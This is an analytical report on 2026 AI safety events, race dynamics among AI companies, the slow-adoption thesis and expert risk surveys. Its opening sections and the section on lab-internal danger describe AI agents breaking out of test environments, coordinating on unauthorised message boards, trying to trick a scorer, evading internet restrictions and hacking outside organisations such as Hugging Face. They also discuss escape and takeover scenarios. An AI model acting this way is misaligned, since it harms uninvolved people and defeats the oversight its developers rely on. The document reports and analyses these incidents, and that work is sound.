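OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or ignored several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security.

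Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the monitoring it uses for customers would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

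Nobody outside the company has confirmed that claim. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They received about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI limited their review to the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. They could not assess the safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the planned repairs. Their account of what the agents did is therefore much better supported than OpenAI's assurance that its products would not do the same.

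### Other break-ins and what they show

OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

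These incidents show that AI agents can harm people who have nothing to do with a test. They also show that agents can find one another, share discoveries and divide up work without instructions, and that their developers may take days to notice. The incidents lend some support to Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, since agents whose only task was to pass a test collected passwords and infrastructure to do it.

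The incidents are not evidence of superintelligence. Skilled human hackers also break into companies, and the agents differed mainly in their number and persistence. The agents also misunderstood the scorer they were trying to trick. Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they had a plan beyond the test. The agents' task in the tests was to find and exploit weaknesses, so attacking an outside system was closer to their assigned work than it would be for an agent booking flights.

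Faulty set-ups explain how several of the attacks became possible, but not why the agents went on to targets outside their tasks, and a company cannot assume it will never set up a test wrongly again. These cases are a poor basis for estimating the danger in ordinary use, however, because nobody has published the number of test runs in which agents had a similar opportunity and left it alone. Without that number, dozens of incidents could mean a high rate or a very low one.

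In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as misaligned as the one in July, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities will improve while alignment and security do not. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised scope in OpenAI's test, but it completed more unrequested attacks than Sol in the British government's test.

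### Eleven decisions

In the race models, a company or country takes more risks when a hostile rival is close behind. If that is happening in AI, rivals' positions should affect how cautious each company or country is. The table lists the main decisions of 2026 and whether a rival's position appears to have changed them.

| Date | Actor | Decision | Stated reason | Did a rival's position change it? |
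|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Dropped its unconditional promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate | A pause makes less sense without a significant lead | Yes, towards less caution |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training | Safety work after the July attack | No sign of it |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Announced a halt to outside cyber tests and a pause of several weeks in riskier training | Better alignment and security | No sign of it |
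| 12–13 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised outside evaluators access like an employee's | Others can verify safety practices | Yes for OpenAI, towards more caution |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Security incidents | No: OpenAI says it didn't know rivals' standards |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No sign of it |
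| Late September | United States and China | Agreed to create a channel for AI incidents | Urgent communication | Yes: it needed both |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord | Companies should police themselves | Unclear: rivals signed together |
| 16 November | United States | Tightened controls on AI chips | To stop Chinese firms using them through data centres abroad | Yes: it was aimed at a rival |
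| 19 November | United States | Rejected international regulation | Rules would stifle AI | Yes, towards less caution |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait before new models help with research | Better security and alignment | No: it acted alone |

Only the chip controls are legally binding. A company that stops training gives something up, but it can resume whenever it likes. Making a promise or statement means giving up even less, at least until someone has to act on it.

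### Fear of falling behind

Anthropic's decision in February to loosen its safety policy is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The change is almost exactly what the 2013 race model predicts.

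One reasonable defence of the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most dangerous system first. But every company can make this argument about the others. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company whose rule is to pause only when it has a significant lead might seldom pause.

Governments express the same fear. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's word for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management (Daily Jagran, 2026). He has repeatedly warned that global rules could hold the United States back in its race with China (Daily Sabah). When Amodei called for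 a slower pace in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Amodei (2026) shares some of this fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a complete stop to AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. He therefore supports a slower pace at home and controls on what China can buy.

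The chip controls follow this logic. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own. A longer American lead could make a slowdown safer, as Amodei hopes, but it would help less if the controls also made China more hostile.

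AI companies face pressure from investors as well as rivals. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance about the others. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also points to investors. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Shareholders would want a company to grow even if it had no competitors. However, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

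### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026 without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. This is evidence against the strongest version of the race claim, which is that no company can risk slowing down unless its rivals do too.

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of software tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces this decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Reports that OpenAI had shelved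 GPT-6.1 Astra followed days later.

OpenAI wrote in an essay of 30 November that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). Brockman has said that OpenAI also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

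OpenAI has not quantified the competitive harm, but there are reasons to think it was moderate. GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by late November, so customers waited only a month or two longer than planned for a new flagship model. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in early September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. A company short of computing power can profitably use at least some of the chips it frees from training.

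The pauses also followed OpenAI's own security failures. A company whose agents keep breaking out of their test environments has good reasons to stop and repair them even if it cares only about profit, since another attack could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The pauses therefore show that a company can react to an accident despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that it would hold back before one. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that it is unclear whether the September pause has ended.

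Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, echoed the warning. Siddiqui lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the reasons for OpenAI's more cautious tone. Another former Anthropic employee had published an open letter by early December. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, which can make a company more careful if many of them care about safety.

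### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's November decision is better evidence of restraint, because the company says no safety or security incident caused it. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then.

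Google was releasing models quickly at the time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article and not a strong source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic waited despite these releases, at least for a few weeks.

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, the company is giving up about as much progress as it used to make in twelve weeks. But Anthropic can continue research and serve customers during the delay, and until January nobody can tell whether it has kept to the plan.

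### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so he thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

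He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first. He warned that some agreements between companies to limit the pace would be legally difficult without government support. This obstacle is missing from most race models, in which competitors that want to cooperate only have to trust one another.

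Rivals responded within a day. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Before the essay appeared, Altman had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other companies, so Amodei may have persuaded him more about how to slow down than whether to.

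OpenAI's matching promise is the clearest case of one company's caution spreading to another. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says job applicants help drive it. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies often become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices mainly to fit in there. He also argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety involves racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

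The promise has been hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz writes that both companies are letting evaluators in but withholding employee-level access to protect their intellectual property. Admitting evaluators makes later promises to slow down easier to check, which matters if distrust is the main obstacle, but it doesn't slow a company down by itself.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of frontier AI and set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

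The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help to develop the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with an initial wait of 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he asks readers to suppose that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

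Even 84 days overstates the effect, because a company can keep using its previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a company that works with the old one for 14 days falls only a little over two days behind. If the new model would double the pace, the company falls seven days behind. With a 90-day wait, the corresponding delays are 15 and 45 days. The limit therefore slows development most when each model speeds up research a great deal, which is when Amodei most wants it to. The wait is also meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build another, but two weeks is not much time for that either.

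Other critics object to giving the government this power at all. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favour. These are real dangers of regulation, but letting the companies set the pace would leave the same decisions to even fewer people.

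In OpenAI's essay of the same day, Altman and Brockman call for shared standards so that companies do not suffer for being cautious. They thereby admit that a rival's behaviour can affect how careful a company is willing to be. Unlike Amodei, they propose no way to enforce the standards, as Webtekno notes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity, the measure the company favours for setting limits, is hard to compare between companies.

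### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still reduce mistrust if auditors checked every company in a similar way and published their findings.

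The United States and China also agreed in late September to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, and they were due to settle the details when Trump met President Xi Jinping again on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

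Neither description includes a limit on AI capabilities or a way to check compliance. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, calls the point about military decisions the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), she notes that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. A working incident channel could still help. If AI agents attacked a Chinese power grid during a faulty American test, for instance, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

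### China's safety measures

Chinese policy gives some reason to doubt the assumption, held by many Americans who oppose a slowdown, that China would continue regardless. In September the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 explicitly added the risk of losing control of AI, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke argues that the Communist Party has its own motive for caution, because an uncontrollable AI system could threaten the party's hold on power.

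Chinese companies have also started to do more about safety. One analysis that Thorbecke cites found safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. But in recent weeks Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek has hired outside evaluators to check whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot deliberately made its newest model weaker at cyber tasks, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its flagship closed.

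These steps weaken the claim that caution in the United States would only let a reckless China win. But the framework is a policy document, the law is still a plan, and a company can publish a safety report without slowing down. There is also distrust in China, where the state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. His support for chip controls makes that reading understandable, even if his concern about safety is sincere.

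### Proposals in Congress

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. It is much stricter than Amodei's proposal, which would let development continue at a controlled pace. The bill would bind every company in the United States at once, so no American company could gain by ignoring it. Because it would not bind Chinese companies, the statistician Will Fithian wants the United States to stop training new frontier models and negotiate a matching deal with China.

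Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and some of them want to act quickly. Representative Yassamin Ansari said regulation could not wait until 2027. But the new majority takes office only in January, when unfinished bills lapse and supporters must reintroduce them. Trump could veto a ban or a speed limit, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

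## Economic records and the case for slow change

New laws on AI may take years to pass, but that delay would do less harm if AI also took years to change society. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this change will take decades, though they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did. Their claim is mainly about slow adoption, so they don't think an impressive new model weakens it or a disappointing one strengthens it.

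### From invention to institutional change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's World Bank conference talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Research |
| Products | A code editor that includes AI | Making a model useful and reliable for a particular job |
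| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Learning where the tool helps and where it fails |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations, professional habits and laws |

Adaptation is usually the slowest stage, because many people have to change together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

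In a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But almost a year after ChatGPT first included "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Surveys can mislead in a similar way. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

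The figure for thinking models also shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn a new habit. But a product update can't change medical liability law, so this example is weak evidence about the last stage.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from how much it can change in the world. A system might know how to run a bank but be unable to move money without access to an account. They argue that many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the system, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. These limits include professional licences, liability for damage and restrictions on access. They think people can control AI this way even if its goals are wrong, and that this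 isn't especially hard.

They also think people will remain more competitive than comparisons with an unaided human brain suggest, because people use tools, including AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The June 2026 experiment in which AI systems outdid professional canvassers weakens the second prediction but does not refute it, since giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests.

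Slow adoption would give society time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to absorb and repair harms that nobody predicted. In July 2026 Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that ordinary policies, such as helping people learn new skills, can work if the change takes decades, but that nothing could happen fast enough if it took a year or two. He also admitted that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media. Governments can therefore respond too late even when a technology spreads slowly. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience also leaves room for laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

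### The electric factory

*AI as Normal Technology* uses electricity as its main historical comparison. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but according to the paper, the large productivity gains did not come until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts that were connected to the machines by belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor but changed nothing else gained little, as Narayanan explained to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

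The gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft. This required new layouts, different jobs for the staff and often new buildings, so an owner whose steam factory still worked had a good reason to wait until it wore out. An insurance company that gives its clerks a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval is making much the same mistake as an owner who replaced the steam engine but kept the shaft.

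The comparison with electricity could fail in several ways. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need for AI, so they don't have to wait for wiring or new buildings. AI might also help managers redesign their companies, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone design a better factory. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, although new competitors are much less of a threat to a hospital or a tax office.

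The essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what work they would move to if machines also replace brain power. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. We would expect a slow start both from a technology that stays slow and from one that later speeds up.

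The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good example but thinks other cases deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technology, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. The forty years that electrification took to raise productivity are therefore a weak guide to how long AI will take or how large its gains will be.

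### More use, little change in profits

The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, in answer to the same question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) discuss these figures. If the share keeps rising at that pace, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031, though the spread of a new technology often speeds up before it slows down.

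A count of firms gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Counting workers gives a higher figure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies showing that nearly 50% of American workers use AI. Neither count shows whether people use it for an occasional email or for most of their work.

Large companies are adopting AI agents faster than smaller ones. TechRadar's *Well it's about time*, citing McKinsey's 2026 survey, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations was little changed at 22%. Use also varied by business function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing.

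In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of profit. The figure a year earlier was 39% (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). With 1,719 responses in 2026, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

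These answers fit the electricity comparison, but they are opinions rather than audited accounts. The profit question also doesn't measure growth among companies that already benefit, because a company whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 10% counts as one "yes" both times. Competition may also pass the benefit to customers. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and halves its price, clients gain a lot even if no firm earns more.

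### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Programming is a good test of slow adoption because AI is very capable at it and few laws restrict its use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied records of AI tool use by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. They also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

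They attribute the shortfall to work that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for scarce human effort. A standard formula shows what that implies. Let A be the part of the work that AI does and H the part that people do, both starting at 1, and suppose the two parts matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

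Y = ((A^−3 + H^−3)/2)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A rises a millionfold, output rises by only 26%. If AI speeds up the human part, H, by 180% as well, output rises by 180%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why further improvements in coding alone may add little, and why output would rise far more if AI could take over the rest of the job.

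In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI has reduced the time spent on the middle layer, writing the code. People still decide what customers need, and they test the result, maintain it and answer for its failures. Narayanan told Mounk that each layer makes up about a third of the work and that the outer two have grown to fill the time saved.

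Mounk replied that this might only reflect the present stage of the technology, and that companies designed around AI might need far less human judgement in ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor give two answers in their essay. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use AI for it, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage. And even if AI could do everything, laws and professional norms could still hold a person accountable for the result.

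The second answer depends on what accountability requires. If an engineer has to understand a system before approving it, human understanding limits the pace, but if a signature is enough, one engineer could approve the work of a thousand agents in a morning. Competition would push companies towards requiring only a signature. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that their view is partly a recommendation, and they call for better data on whether people are supervising AI less carefully in high-stakes work.

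### Layoffs and the missing junior jobs

Companies often blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. When Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, its chief executive mainly cited AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been demanding cuts, and that 150 of the jobs were in the augmented-reality division rather than spread across the roles AI does best. New York asks employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if automation is a reason. By late May only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may have reasons not to tick it, so the true number could be higher.

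Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effects, because a company can shrink more cheaply by not replacing people who leave. Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a larger effect among young workers. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast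 as in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers came mainly from slower hiring in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, agree that young workers in these fields are struggling but think the diagnosis is flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies. AI probably explains some of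 the gap, but nobody knows how much.

Even if AI explains only part of the pattern, the pattern casts doubt on the idea that people will stay in charge of deciding and checking. Experienced engineers learned to judge code partly by writing it when they were junior. If companies stop hiring juniors because AI writes the code, in fifteen years they may have too few people who can tell whether the code is good. Slow change could hide this shortage, because total employment might look healthy until today's experienced engineers retire.

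### The growth of AI company revenue

The revenue of AI companies is growing much faster than the share of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can exceed what a fast-growing company earns in the year.

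These figures do not contradict the Census survey, because a company that already uses AI can spend far more on it without changing the survey's count of companies that use AI. A software firm might have paid $20 a month for each engineer's chatbot and now pay hundreds for agents that run all day. Higher spending doesn't prove that the buyer gained anything, but companies rarely keep increasing a bill this quickly if they think they are getting nothing in return.

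The two companies' combined reported revenue is about $135 billion a year. That equals less than half a percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. If it tripled each year for three more years, it would pass $3.6 trillion, more than a tenth of today's American GDP. So unless growth slows sharply before the end of the decade, people will no longer be able to call AI adoption slow. The revenue also pays for chips, which AI companies can use for research even if most of the economy hasn't adopted AI.

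### A dangerous system inside one company

The main objection to relying on slow adoption is that a system might be dangerous without being widely adopted. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's account with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress depends on a long exchange between research and ordinary use, so each advance comes only after people have tried the last one. If a lab can make most of its progress with its own agents and experiments, it doesn't have to wait for ordinary use.

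The attack on Hugging Face showed that an AI model can cause harm before any business has bought it or reorganised around it. An unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the activity, and its actions did not depend on the share of firms using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They could reply that OpenAI had deployed the model by giving the agents tools and a network to run on, and that tighter access limits would have prevented the attack. This reply is fair, and it supports practical measures like those Linch proposes in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*: outside auditors to monitor internal deployments, company logs for untested models, and mandatory reports of serious incidents. But if internal use counts as deployment, it may follow development by only hours, and the decades Narayanan and Kapoor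 expect deployment to take in the wider economy offer no protection.

Their stronger reply is that improving its own design would not give such a system factories, legal authority or the cooperation of people who run the power grid. While the economy still depends on human workers, an AI system that tried to replace people would lose the workers who keep its data centres running. Slow adoption, especially of robots, preserves that dependence, which would make a lasting takeover harder. But a system could still do enormous damage first, or get people to work for it by paying and deceiving them.

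In the September 2025 post, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because of these outside limits. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes the first claim less certain but does not settle the second. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a note to the post that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

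Slow adoption would help most against gradual disempowerment and a coup by an automated army, because both depend on AI replacing people across society. It would also give voters more time to notice what they were losing. It would do little to prevent a cyberattack from inside a lab, an executive giving a model secret loyalties, or a company using its best system to pull ahead of every rival.

Slow adoption could make some of the dangers of advanced AI worse. Suppose an AI company's internal agents become excellent at finding weaknesses in software, while hospitals and water companies take five years to approve similar tools for defence. If the agents escaped, or someone stole the model, the hospitals and water companies would have to defend themselves with the methods they use today.

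## Expert surveys and forecasts

Researchers have asked thousands of experts to estimate when highly capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Knowing this would help hospitals and water companies plan their defences. The estimates show what experts expect and how much they disagree, but they are much weaker evidence of what will happen.

### What 1,580 researchers think of the danger

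AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth in a series of surveys that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published it in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 came out. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied.

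One question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high numbers. In 2023 the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

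The question has no time limit, and it combines extinction with a permanent loss of power. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under the rule of machines might give the same answer as one who expects everybody to die. But the wording seems to matter little. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports similar medians for four versions of the question in 2023, 5% for three and 10% for the other. Respondents with no good way to estimate the risk may have chosen a small round number regardless of the wording.

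The researchers worried more about how people would use AI than about AI pursuing bad goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They disagreed about which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

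### How the question changes the date

The same survey shows how strongly wording can affect forecasts of AGI. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the forecast probability reached 50% in 2042. When it asked when all occupations could be automated, the probability reached 50% in 2098.

The survey's forecast is 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can do all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so consistent answers would put the two dates close together, or put occupations earlier. The gap is 56 years, down from 69 in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. Perhaps "every task" makes respondents think of test results, while "all occupations" reminds them of surgeons, priests and customers who prefer a human being. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why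 the gap is so large. It is about three times as large as the change in the forecast for tasks since 2016, when that forecast was 2061, so a headline that reports only 2042 leaves out most of the uncertainty.

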